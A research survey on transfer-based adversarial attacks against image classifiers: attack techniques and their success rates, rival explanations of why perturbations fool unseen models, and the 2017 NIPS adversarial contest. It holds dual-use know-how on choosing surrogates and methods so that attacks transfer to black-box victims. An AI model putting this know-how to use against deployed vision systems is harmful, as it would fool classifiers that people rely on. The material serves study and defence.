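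When Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack fooled DenseNet-121 on 94.5% of pictures, compared with 79.6% for plain projected gradient descent. On a vision transformer, the rates were 38.3% and 21.2%. FIA, a later method that mainly disturbs the features that matter most for the correct label, reached 61.8% on the transformer.

The choice of layer affects how often perturbations transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that a middle layer of ResNet-50 always gave the best results and that the last layer did much worse, perhaps because its features are too specific to one network. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), a fuller version of the work by Huang and colleagues, reports that an attacker can pick a layer close to the best using only the surrogate.

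### Flat regions of the loss

Suppose one perturbation raises the surrogate's loss to 10, but a slight further change to the picture would drop it to 2. Another raises the loss only to 8, but the loss stays above 7 for every small change. If the victim's loss has a similar shape but is slightly shifted, the second perturbation is more likely to transfer, because it sits on a broad plateau instead of a narrow peak. The idea again comes from training, where networks whose weights lie in a flat valley of the loss often do better on new data.

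*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) turned this idea into an attack that raises the loss while penalizing large gradients at points around the current picture. If the gradient is small throughout this neighbourhood, the loss hardly changes there. Computing the penalty's effect exactly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network, so the method estimates them from the difference between gradients at nearby points.

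In the TransferAttack benchmark, this attack fooled the vision transformer ViT on 50.1% of pictures, compared with 14.5% for momentum alone. The best gradient-based method there, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), also searches for flat regions and fooled ViT on 68.4%.

Nobody has fully explained why flatness helps, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that the theoretical basis remains underexplored. Flatness alone is not enough, because an ordinary photograph that the network labels confidently also lies in a flat region, but one where the loss is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes this tradeoff as a major difficulty, since an attack has to find a flat region while keeping the loss high enough to be effective.

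### Slightly robust surrogates

An attacker can also change the surrogate. Adversarial training smooths a network's loss and makes the network rely on features that small pixel changes cannot easily disturb. A perturbation has to alter those features to fool such a network, and other networks may use them too. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) proposed using slightly robust surrogates, particularly for targeted attacks.

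Zhao and colleagues tested two robust versions of ResNet-50, which gave very different results. The first kept 96.4% accuracy on the clean test pictures. The table compares untargeted attacks on both versions to projected gradient descent on the standard network. The final column shows results for an adversarially trained victim that already mislabelled 22.2% of the clean pictures.

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained victim |
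|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| First robust version | 99.1% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 24.8% |
| Second robust version | 77.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% | 62.0% |

The attack on the standard surrogate had no measurable effect on the adversarially trained victim, and the attack on the first robust surrogate raised that victim's error less than three points above its clean error. The second robust surrogate worked much better against that victim but slightly worse than the standard surrogate against DenseNet-121. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained therefore cannot tell which surrogate to use, although both robust surrogates easily beat the standard one against the transformer.

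Robust surrogates also change which other techniques help. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing reduces transfer when the surrogate is robust, although earlier work had treated it as useful with any surrogate.

A surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. Zhao and colleagues also tested IAA, a method that aims to improve transfer by replacing the surrogate's sharp-cornered activation functions with smooth ones and adjusting the network's internal scaling. The modified ResNet-50 labelled only 34.9% of clean pictures correctly, yet 99.5% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled DenseNet-121.

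### Targeted transfer

Most of these methods make it easier to cause a mistake of any kind in another network, but far fewer adversarial examples make that network give a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the ordinary momentum attack's targeted success rate on unseen networks stayed below 3%, and the best momentum variant averaged 9.4%. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated the probability that targeted examples made from a given picture would transfer. The average was 0.02, and no picture exceeded 0.6.

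Targeted attacks are harder to transfer partly because networks differ in the wrong labels they assign, as the maps by Liu and colleagues showed. A targeted attack has to add something that other networks also classify as the target, which is closer to drawing a faint picture of the target than to disturbing the original image.

The usual loss makes targeted attacks harder to transfer. A targeted attack normally minimises the cross-entropy −log pₜ, where pₜ is the surrogate's probability for the target label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the target's logit zₜ is −(1 − pₜ), so its size falls from 0.5 when pₜ is 0.5 to 0.01 when pₜ is 0.99. By then the loss does little to raise the target's logit, although another network may still be far from assigning the picture the target label. In a plain attack, taking the gradient's sign keeps this shrinkage from reducing the step size.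 With momentum, if the attack adds up gradients without rescaling them, the tiny late gradients can no longer change the direction set by the early ones.

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used a simpler loss, −zₜ, where zₜ is the target's logit. The loss's derivative with respect to that logit is always −1, so the attack keeps raising the target score however confident the surrogate becomes. The leading targeted methods at the time needed extra data and trained at least one additional model for every target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that simple attacks needing neither could transfer surprisingly well if they ran for enough steps. Other researchers had missed this because they usually stopped after a few steps, before targeted attacks reached full strength. Untargeted momentum attacks peak within about ten steps, but stopping there can make targeted transfer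 look almost impossible. TransferAttack now uses 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

Success still depends heavily on the pair of networks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) perturbed pictures toward random target labels, using the cross-entropy loss and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 44.9% of them, VGG-16 to 30.5%, and Inception v3 to only 3.9%. The paper's method then fine-tunes the pictures using the surrogate's inner features and averages the intermediate versions. This raised the three rates to 66.3%, 60.2% and 13.6%. The gain was smaller for pictures made with the logit attack, about ten points on DenseNet-121, though success on Inception v3 still nearly doubled.

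In TransferAttack's tests with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the best targeted attack was L2T, which learns at every step which combination of picture transformations to apply. It succeeded on 80.5% of pictures against VGG-16, 79.4% against Inception v3 and 41.5% against ViT. Targeted transfer is therefore no longer rare between undefended networks, but the same attack succeeded on only 0.2% of pictures against an adversarially trained network.

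### Which gains survive equal settings?

Papers that propose a transfer attack normally report that it beats earlier ones, but they often give the new attack more computation or leave out a strong rival. Zhao and colleagues reran older and newer attacks under common conditions, as did TransferAttack, and their rankings sometimes differed. The table shows untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 on Inception v3 with a budget of 16. In TransferAttack, the last five methods include momentum, while Zhao and colleagues tested each technique on its own.

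| Technique | TransferAttack | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated attack alone | 17.7% | 43.6% |
| Momentum | 37.4% | 55.8% |
| Random resizing | 57.1% | 69.8% |
| Translation | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Brightness scaling | 52.1% | 61.8% |
| Averaging gradients over noisy copies | 57.3% | 67.1% |
| Mixing in other pictures (Admix) | 67.7% | 53.4% |

Even the plain iterated attack succeeded more than twice as often in one study as in the other. The studies used different pictures and numbers of steps, and possibly different weights for the same network designs. According to TransferAttack's report, newer downloadable weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the old ones. It is hard to judge an attack's strength from a success rate quoted without these details.

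Admix transferred better than random resizing in TransferAttack but worse in the other study. Much of the difference probably comes from how many copies of the picture each attack used. An attack that transforms the picture at random can average the gradient over several transformed copies at each step, which improves transfer but multiplies the computation. Random resizing originally used one copy, while Admix and other later methods used several. When Zhao and colleagues gave all these attacks five copies, random resizing did best and Admix did very poorly.

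In attacks from Inception v3 on ResNet-50, for example, adding random noise to 20 copies of each picture succeeded on 68.62% of pictures, compared with 65.38% for random resizing with one copy. With 20 copies, random resizing succeeded on 76.46%.

TransferAttack fixed the perturbation budget and the number of steps but not the computation per step, so its ranking partly reflects how much computation each method uses. This matters most for its highest scores. The transformation method OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of pictures, compared with 27.5% for random resizing, and several flatness methods also did well. Many recent attacks compute several gradients per step, and the benchmark's report recommends that future papers state how much computation their attacks use. The large gains on a very different network suggest that these methods have improved on momentum and simple resizing, but it is still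 unclear how much of the lead would remain if all methods used the same amount of computation.

Some claimed advances were not improvements even without that correction. TransferAttack lists 21 gradient-based methods after the one that averages gradients over noisy copies, and ten of them had a lower average success rate than that method. A few of the ten may still be useful because they need less computation.

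Newer ways of combining surrogates did little better. With four surrogates, a plain ensemble succeeded on 66.8% of pictures, averaged over 13 networks and defences. Of seven newer methods, AdaEA reached 67.1%, MBA reached 74.1%, and the other five did worse than the plain ensemble. The report concludes that methods which adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients outperform simple averaging, and cites four of them, but in its own results only AdaEA did, by 0.3 points. MBA instead draws many slightly different surrogates from around one trained network. The published averages include the four surrogates, which nearly every method fools. MBA's advantage is larger on the other nine networks and defences, where it averaged 63% and the plain ensemble 52%.

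Targeted attacks show similar discrepancies. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that its method, SU, beat an earlier method, ODI, by an average of 6 percentage points. In the TransferAttack benchmark, ODI averaged 21.9% and SU 10.8%. Both results could be correct, because the original paper combined SU with other techniques and the benchmark did not. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, had the highest average of the transformation methods at 56.6%, compared with 41.3% for the best one designed for targeted attacks, although according to the benchmark's report the targeted designs generally perform better.

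Momentum and random resizing are the safest choices among the older methods, since each clearly improved on the plain iterated attack in both studies. The evidence for feature attacks is less settled. FIA and a similar method were the best feature attacks in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, whereas TransferAttack found large differences among feature attacks and better results from newer ones.

Perturbations with the same budget can also differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues compared the altered images on five measures of image similarity, and almost all the transfer attacks made more noticeable changes than plain projected gradient descent. Some of the improvement in transfer therefore comes with more visible changes, which the usual comparison does not measure.

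Researchers also tend to test on the same images. TransferAttack and many earlier studies use the 1,000 development images from the 2017 contest, each with a correct label and a target label. Sharing them makes results easier to compare and prevents researchers from picking easy targets. But researchers have tuned their methods on these images for years, often with the same perturbation budget and many of the same networks, so some settings may work better on these images than on others. With only 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% on a single victim model also has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The margin for the difference between two attacks is often smaller when both use the same images, but a lead of 0.3 points is still weak evidence that one attack is better.

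Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 images at random from ImageNet's validation set, keeping only those that four standard networks labelled correctly. Their rankings therefore do not depend on the 1,000 contest images. But they also changed the attack settings, so one cannot tell from their results how much of any published gain came from tuning on the contest images.

Although that study used new pictures, every victim model except Google Cloud Vision had been trained on the same public photo collection as the surrogates. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises common evaluations for relying on prior knowledge that a true black-box attacker would not have. Success rates from such tests may overstate how often an attack would work against a model trained on private data with its own set of labels.

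## Why do perturbations made for one model fool another?

The surrogate and victim models usually learn the same task from similar images, so they may end up with similar weights, similar boundaries between labels, or a reliance on the same patterns in the images. Each of the main explanations of transfer starts from one of these similarities. Researchers have tested each explanation, mostly on small networks, and found cases it does not cover.

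### Similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data. They therefore attributed transfer to similar weights across models.

Two linear classifiers show how similar the weights have to be. Each has a list of weights, called its weight vector, and the cosine similarity of two weight vectors is

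c = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. An attacker who moves a picture a distance t straight towards the first classifier's boundary changes that classifier's score by t‖w₁‖ and the other's by c·t‖w₂‖. If the picture starts at distance d from both boundaries, it crosses the first at t = d and the second at t = d/c. With c = 0.3, the attacker has to move the picture about 3.3 times as far as in a direct attack on the second classifier.

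A cosine of 0.3 is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. Under the maximum-change rule, the signs of the weights matter instead. Suppose all the second classifier's weights have the same size, and 65% of them have the same sign as the corresponding weights in the first classifier. A fast gradient sign attack on the first classifier then moves 65% of the pixel values in the direction that helps fool the second and 35% in the opposite direction, so it has 30% of the effect of a direct attack on the second.

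Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation can fool a network, too, if it is large enough and its direction has a positive dot product with the network's gradient. To test whether networks resemble linear classifiers, they altered MNIST digits to fool a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about pictures close to a stored pattern. When the deep network and the linear classifier both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Unrelated mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time.

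The researchers concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain all the shared mistakes. They also combined twelve deep networks trained with different random seeds. The combined group misclassified 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one member, nearly as many as the 91.1% it misclassified when the digits were altered to fool all twelve.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption that a network is linear near a picture. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they compute one weighted sum within a small region and a different one in the next. The paper computed where these regions begin and end along a line, and found that the line from a picture to its fast-gradient copy crossed many of them, considerably more than lines in random directions did. This rules out strict linearity, but the number of regions does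 not measure how much the slope changes between them, and the attack works as long as the loss rises overall.

Evidence from larger networks is a more serious problem. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* points out that the original evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that Liu and colleagues found no such alignment with the weights on ImageNet. Yet in their maps, the regions where models predicted the correct label largely coincided across models.

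### Boundaries that lie close together

An attack can transfer between two models whose gradients don't closely match if the regions where the models give wrong labels overlap widely. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated the size of this overlap by counting perpendicular directions that lead to a wrong label.

Their method extends the cosine calculation. In a linear approximation, a direction with cosine α to the gradient reaches the boundary at 1/α times the shortest distance. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of these directions can have a cosine of α. An attacker who can move 3.3 times the shortest distance can therefore choose from about 11 perpendicular directions, and one who can move ten times the distance can choose from 100. The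 more directions work on each of two models, the more likely the models are to share some.

Tramèr and colleagues applied this to MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, limiting each perturbation to a Euclidean length of 5. They also combined the directions at random to test whether points between them were adversarial.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Random combinations that fool the surrogate | Random combinations that fool the victim |
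|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The study is best known for estimating that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions, a number that comes from its pair of fully connected networks. Between the two convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, only about two directions transferred on average.

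They then measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Starting from a digit, they moved towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest digit of another class, or towards a random picture, and recorded where each model changed its label. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either of them. An attack that slightly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross the victim's too. This fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, who found that the smallest possible perturbations transferred poorly until enlarged by half.

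Adversarially training the victim moved its boundary surprisingly little. The average gap between the two models' boundaries in the adversarial direction grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the digit, so a change of about 2.3 would cross both boundaries on average, well within the budget of 5. These measurements are from adversarial training on MNIST in 2017, and stronger forms may move the boundary further.

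Tramèr and colleagues looked to the data to explain this closeness between models, and found an attack that needs no surrogate. To attack models that tell 3s from 7s, they computed the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class along the line between the averages. A person could still easily tell which digit was which. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The attack depends only on the training data, so the direction these models share must come at least partly from the data.

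The same study shows that two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. The researchers compared a linear classifier with a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixel values. On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of every image. In a 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in a 7 both had the same sign. Neither pixel alone identifies the digit, so the linear classifier ignored them, but their product identifies it perfectly, and the quadratic classifier learned to use it.

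Both classifiers were still easy to fool after this change. Ordinary perturbations fooled the linear one, and flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. To fool both, an attacker had to combine the two perturbations. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way. Still, the result shows that transfer depends on which patterns the models learn to use.

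### Useful patterns that small changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks share adversarial examples because they learn the same fragile but useful patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

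E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E means the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but can stop predicting it when an adversary slightly perturbs the input. A classifier can reduce its training loss by using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not.

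An example with two measurements, each with independent, normally distributed noise, shows why every model would learn such a feature. Suppose the first measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first measurement alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the second alone does so 98% of the time. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its squared standard deviation, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of the positive class then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, which puts the example in the wrong class, while lowering the first by 0.2 reduces it only to 4.8. Any good classifier trained on these data will give the second measurement a large weight, so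 the same small change will fool them all.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks rely on such features in real pictures:

1. Train a standard classifier.
2. Choose a new label for each training picture and alter the picture slightly until the classifier gives it that label.
3. Store the altered picture with its new label, which looks wrong to a person.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
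5. Test the new classifier on clean pictures with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the budget was a Euclidean distance of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If spread evenly, this changes each of a picture's 3,072 values by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next class in the list.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
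|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test because it consistently pairs the visible content of the training pictures with the wrong label. If the next class after "cat" is "deer", a network that learned only what people see would call every clean cat a deer and score close to zero. A score of 43.7% means that the perturbations contained information that also helps to classify ordinary pictures.

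If this account is right, network designs that learn more from the altered pictures should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original classifier. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on pictures altered against a ResNet-50. The standard versions of the designs that reached higher accuracy on unaltered pictures were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for that ResNet-50. But five designs is a small sample, and designs that resemble ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

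The researchers also built pictures that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. New networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way were accurate and fairly robust. Ordinary training can therefore produce a robust network if the data contain few fragile features.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The new classifier might have learned from faint but robust cues in the perturbations, such as a slight blue tint for planes. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked this by training a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so robust cues explain some of the new classifier's accuracy with those labels, perhaps more than a linear classifier can detect. With labels chosen by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, below the 10% expected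 from guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the new classifier's accuracy in the fixed-rule version.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through its labels, a process known as distillation. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. The paper argues that if the new network copies features instead, those features must be useful on ordinary pictures, or it would fail the clean test.

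Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. He trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for a small change that minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the loss, f the network under attack, t the target label, y the correct label, and fᵢ one of the ten other networks. The first term pushes f towards the target, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct label. He then tested the pictures on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The last column of the table counts an answer as correct if it matches the shifted label, which is what a network would give if it had learned from the visible content.

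| Attack and budget | Fooled the network under attack | New network gave the target label | Retrained network: correct labels | Retrained network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, maximum change 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, Euclidean distance 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
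| Nakkiran's method, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer, and the new network learned nothing useful about clean pictures from them. He concluded that some adversarial examples exploit real features and others exploit bugs in one network.

He also built a task with no fragile features: telling all-black pictures from all-white ones. The pixels contain a little noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 learned the 10,000 training pictures almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, but a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. It was robust early in training and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

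Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had claimed only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing bugs will therefore not eliminate them. They also saw the non-transferring examples as support for their explanation of transfer. When they added Nakkiran's pictures to their plot of learnability against transfer, the new point fell on the existing trend line.

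That support is weaker than it looks because Nakkiran selected perturbations that did not fool ten ResNet-18 networks. It is unsurprising that they did not fool an eleventh and that it learned little from them. The original experiment's accuracy on clean pictures is stronger evidence. A quirk shared by all ResNets could make a perturbation transfer, but learning that quirk would not enable a network to recognise cats in clean pictures.

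The definition of a non-robust feature remains a weak point. Nakkiran argued that every dataset has non-robust features by definition, because for any robust feature one can define another that agrees with it on all natural pictures but changes abruptly on pictures very close to them. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their theory allows such artificial features, which combine a robust signal with useless noise. But an attack on such a feature would change only the noise, and a network retrained on the result would fail on clean pictures. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definition does.

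### Alignment, gradient size and smoothness

Shared features explain why transfer happens at all, but an attacker would also like to know how well a particular surrogate will work. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trace this to the size of the victim's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. Close to a picture, where the victim's loss is roughly linear, a change of Euclidean length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises it by about

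ε · ‖∇J_v‖ · c

where ∇J_v is the victim's gradient and c is the cosine between the two gradients. Halving either the gradient's size or the cosine has the same effect as halving the budget.

The cosine is the same in both directions, so similarity alone cannot explain why transfer often works better in one direction than the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that adversarial examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, while those made on Inception-v2 transferred much less well to VGG-16. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar imbalance after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on digits altered using an ordinary network, while the ordinary network had an error rate of 40.9% on digits altered using the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training tends to shrink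 the gradient, which would make a network harder to fool without making it a worse surrogate.

The surrogate's loss affects transfer because a complex model's loss can have many small peaks that shift with the training data. Simpler models have steadier losses and are usually better surrogates, according to Demontis and colleagues, who tested the idea on linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, using digits, faces and Android malware. Their account fits the later finding that, among ImageNet networks, AlexNet was often both the best surrogate and the hardest to fool. It also gives a reason why attacks that seek flat regions of the loss transfer well.

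*TRS* (2021), by Yang and colleagues, turns alignment and smoothness into mathematical bounds. They call a model β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between any two pictures, so a small β means a smooth model and β = 0 a linear one. For targeted attacks with a Euclidean budget, they prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which they simplify to

P(transfer) ≥ C − k · √(1 − S)

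S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients across all pictures and labels. C and k depend on the attack's success on the surrogate, the models' ordinary error rates, the budget and β. The guaranteed probability rises with S. A larger β lowers C, raises k and weakens the guarantee.

The formula shows which quantities matter for transfer and how they interact, but it doesn't predict transfer rates. It uses the lowest similarity on any possible image, including images no one would ever take, so the guarantee can easily fall to zero even when attacks transfer well in practice.

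Yang and colleagues also show that perpendicular gradients are not enough to prevent transfer. A gradient describes a model's behavior only in the immediate surroundings of a picture, so two models can have jagged boundaries that run arbitrarily close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found little alignment between the gradients of ImageNet networks whose boundaries had similar outlines. If both models are smooth, though, their gradients change little within the perturbation budget, so perpendicular gradients do keep transfer low.

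Smoothness can therefore help or hinder an attacker. It limits how much gradients change within the perturbation budget, so attacks transfer more reliably between models with similar gradients and less reliably between models with perpendicular ones. Yang and colleagues used this to train groups of networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to have smooth losses and dissimilar gradients. Fewer adversarial examples transferred within these groups, and the groups withstood attacks better than six earlier ensemble defences. The paper reports that both parts of the training contributed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed causes of transfer and transfer fell.

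### Evidence from adversarially trained networks

Slightly robust surrogates make perturbations that transfer well, which is hard to explain if transfer comes from non-robust features alone. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared adversarially trained and standard networks using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a network's answer. The adversarially trained networks relied more on meaningful parts of the picture, while the standard networks concentrated on small areas that differed more from network to network. Perturbations made on one adversarially trained network also transferred well to others, presumably because they disturb the same meaningful regions.

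Adversarial examples did transfer between standard networks with similar designs, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, or a small vision transformer and a larger one. *Defense That Attacks* attributes this to similar designs learning very similar features. Networks may therefore share some features because the data make them useful to any network, and others because their designs are alike.

These results fit the account by Ilyas and colleagues if robustness is a matter of degree. A feature that withstands a change of 4 to each pixel value may fail at 16, so an attacker allowed larger changes can exploit features that a slightly robust network still relies on. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also questions the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, and describes them as entangled within a network. A perturbation aimed at one kind would then also disturb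 the other.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names another cause in its title. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and changing one interferes with others. This would explain transfer only if features overlapped in similar ways in separately trained networks. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists other proposals, including that perturbations transfer less when their effect depends on combinations of many pixel changes.

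### Do the perturbations affect people?

If perturbations contain real features of the target class, people might respond to them too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports such an effect on people who have little time to look. Its argument starts from the idea that a perturbation that fools many different models probably carries information about the target class. The paper notes that such perturbations can develop features that make sense to a person.

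To show that these perturbations also fool people, researchers would need to find that people favour the attacker's target over other wrong answers, or make more mistakes than they do with equally strong noise that carries no information about the target. Lower accuracy alone would not be enough, since any added noise can make a picture harder to recognise at a glance.

People can also recognise something in adversarial pictures without being fooled by them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give each image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label more often than chance. This suggests that people can see some of the patterns, at least when a list of labels prompts them to look. The experiment does not show that the perturbations transfer to human vision, because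 participants were predicting the computer's label rather than reporting what they thought the image showed.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different stages of one process. The data determine which features are useful, and networks that learn the same features tend to have partly aligned gradients. If their losses are smooth enough, the gradients stay aligned across the allowed perturbation size, and an attack that crosses one model's decision boundary also crosses the other's. In the simplest case, the features are the pixel values themselves and the models have similar weights.

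The two explanations make different predictions about which wrong label other networks will choose. If a perturbation works by adding features of the target class, other networks should choose that class too. On small datasets they often do. Nakkiran's ordinary attack transferred its target label 82.5% of the time under the Euclidean budget, although the networks shared the same design. Shared boundaries around the correct class better explain why Liu and colleagues saw almost no targeted transfer from single surrogates on ImageNet. Later targeted attacks transferred much more often between some pairs of networks, so ImageNet networks do seem to share features of the target classes, but simple attacks on one surrogate rarely find them.

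The explanations also predict different results when the victim learns from different data than the surrogate. If transfer depends on patterns in the training images, it should weaken when the victim's data lacks those patterns, even if both models perform the same task. If it depends mainly on similar designs and training methods, changing the data should matter less. The split-MNIST test by Szegedy and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations because both halves of the data contained the same patterns. ImageNet studies have the same limitation when their surrogates and victims learned from the same photographs.

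None of the explanations reliably predicts whether a single altered picture will fool another model. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to tell in advance whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model. Alignment and smoothness can help an attacker choose a surrogate that works more often, but an attacker with only one attempt still depends heavily on luck.

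## How did the 2017 Google Brain competition work, and what were the scores?

In 2017, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain, then one of Google's research groups, organised a contest in which independent teams wrote the attacks and the defences, and each side had an incentive to beat the other. Kurakin and colleagues give two problems as reasons for the contest. Researchers who propose a new attack usually pick the defences it has to beat, and often program those defences themselves, so a successful attack may be strong or may only have beaten badly programmed defences. A new defence, in turn, may look robust only until somebody tries the right attack.

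The organisers would have preferred a mathematical proof that a defence works, but deep networks are hard to analyse. They saw a contest as less conclusive than a proof but much closer to a real security situation than a test by the defence's own inventor.

The contest was part of NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, and ran from 4 July to 1 October 2017 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (NeurIPS, 2017) lists only a chance for top entrants to present their work, with no prize money. Entrants had to publish their code, and *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes how entrants in a 2018 contest built on that code.

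### Tracks, pictures and limits

Teams submitted programs in three tracks. An untargeted attack program received a picture and returned an altered copy. A targeted attack program also received a target label. A defence program received altered pictures and returned a label for each. The organisers ran every attack on the same pictures, then gave all the altered pictures to every defence.

The organizers chose ImageNet's 1,000 classes because they wanted a task hard enough to be interesting and familiar enough for teams to reuse existing classifiers. They collected new pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, to keep teams from tuning their programs to well-known ones. An existing classifier labelled the pictures, and people checked the labels. The organizers gave teams 1,000 pictures for development and kept the 5,000 for the final round secret.

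The organisers deliberately chose easy pictures, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The network from that paper, a baseline defence in the contest, correctly labelled 97.9% of the contest's unaltered pictures, compared with 79.8% of ImageNet's test pictures. The attacks therefore caused nearly all of its mistakes in the contest.

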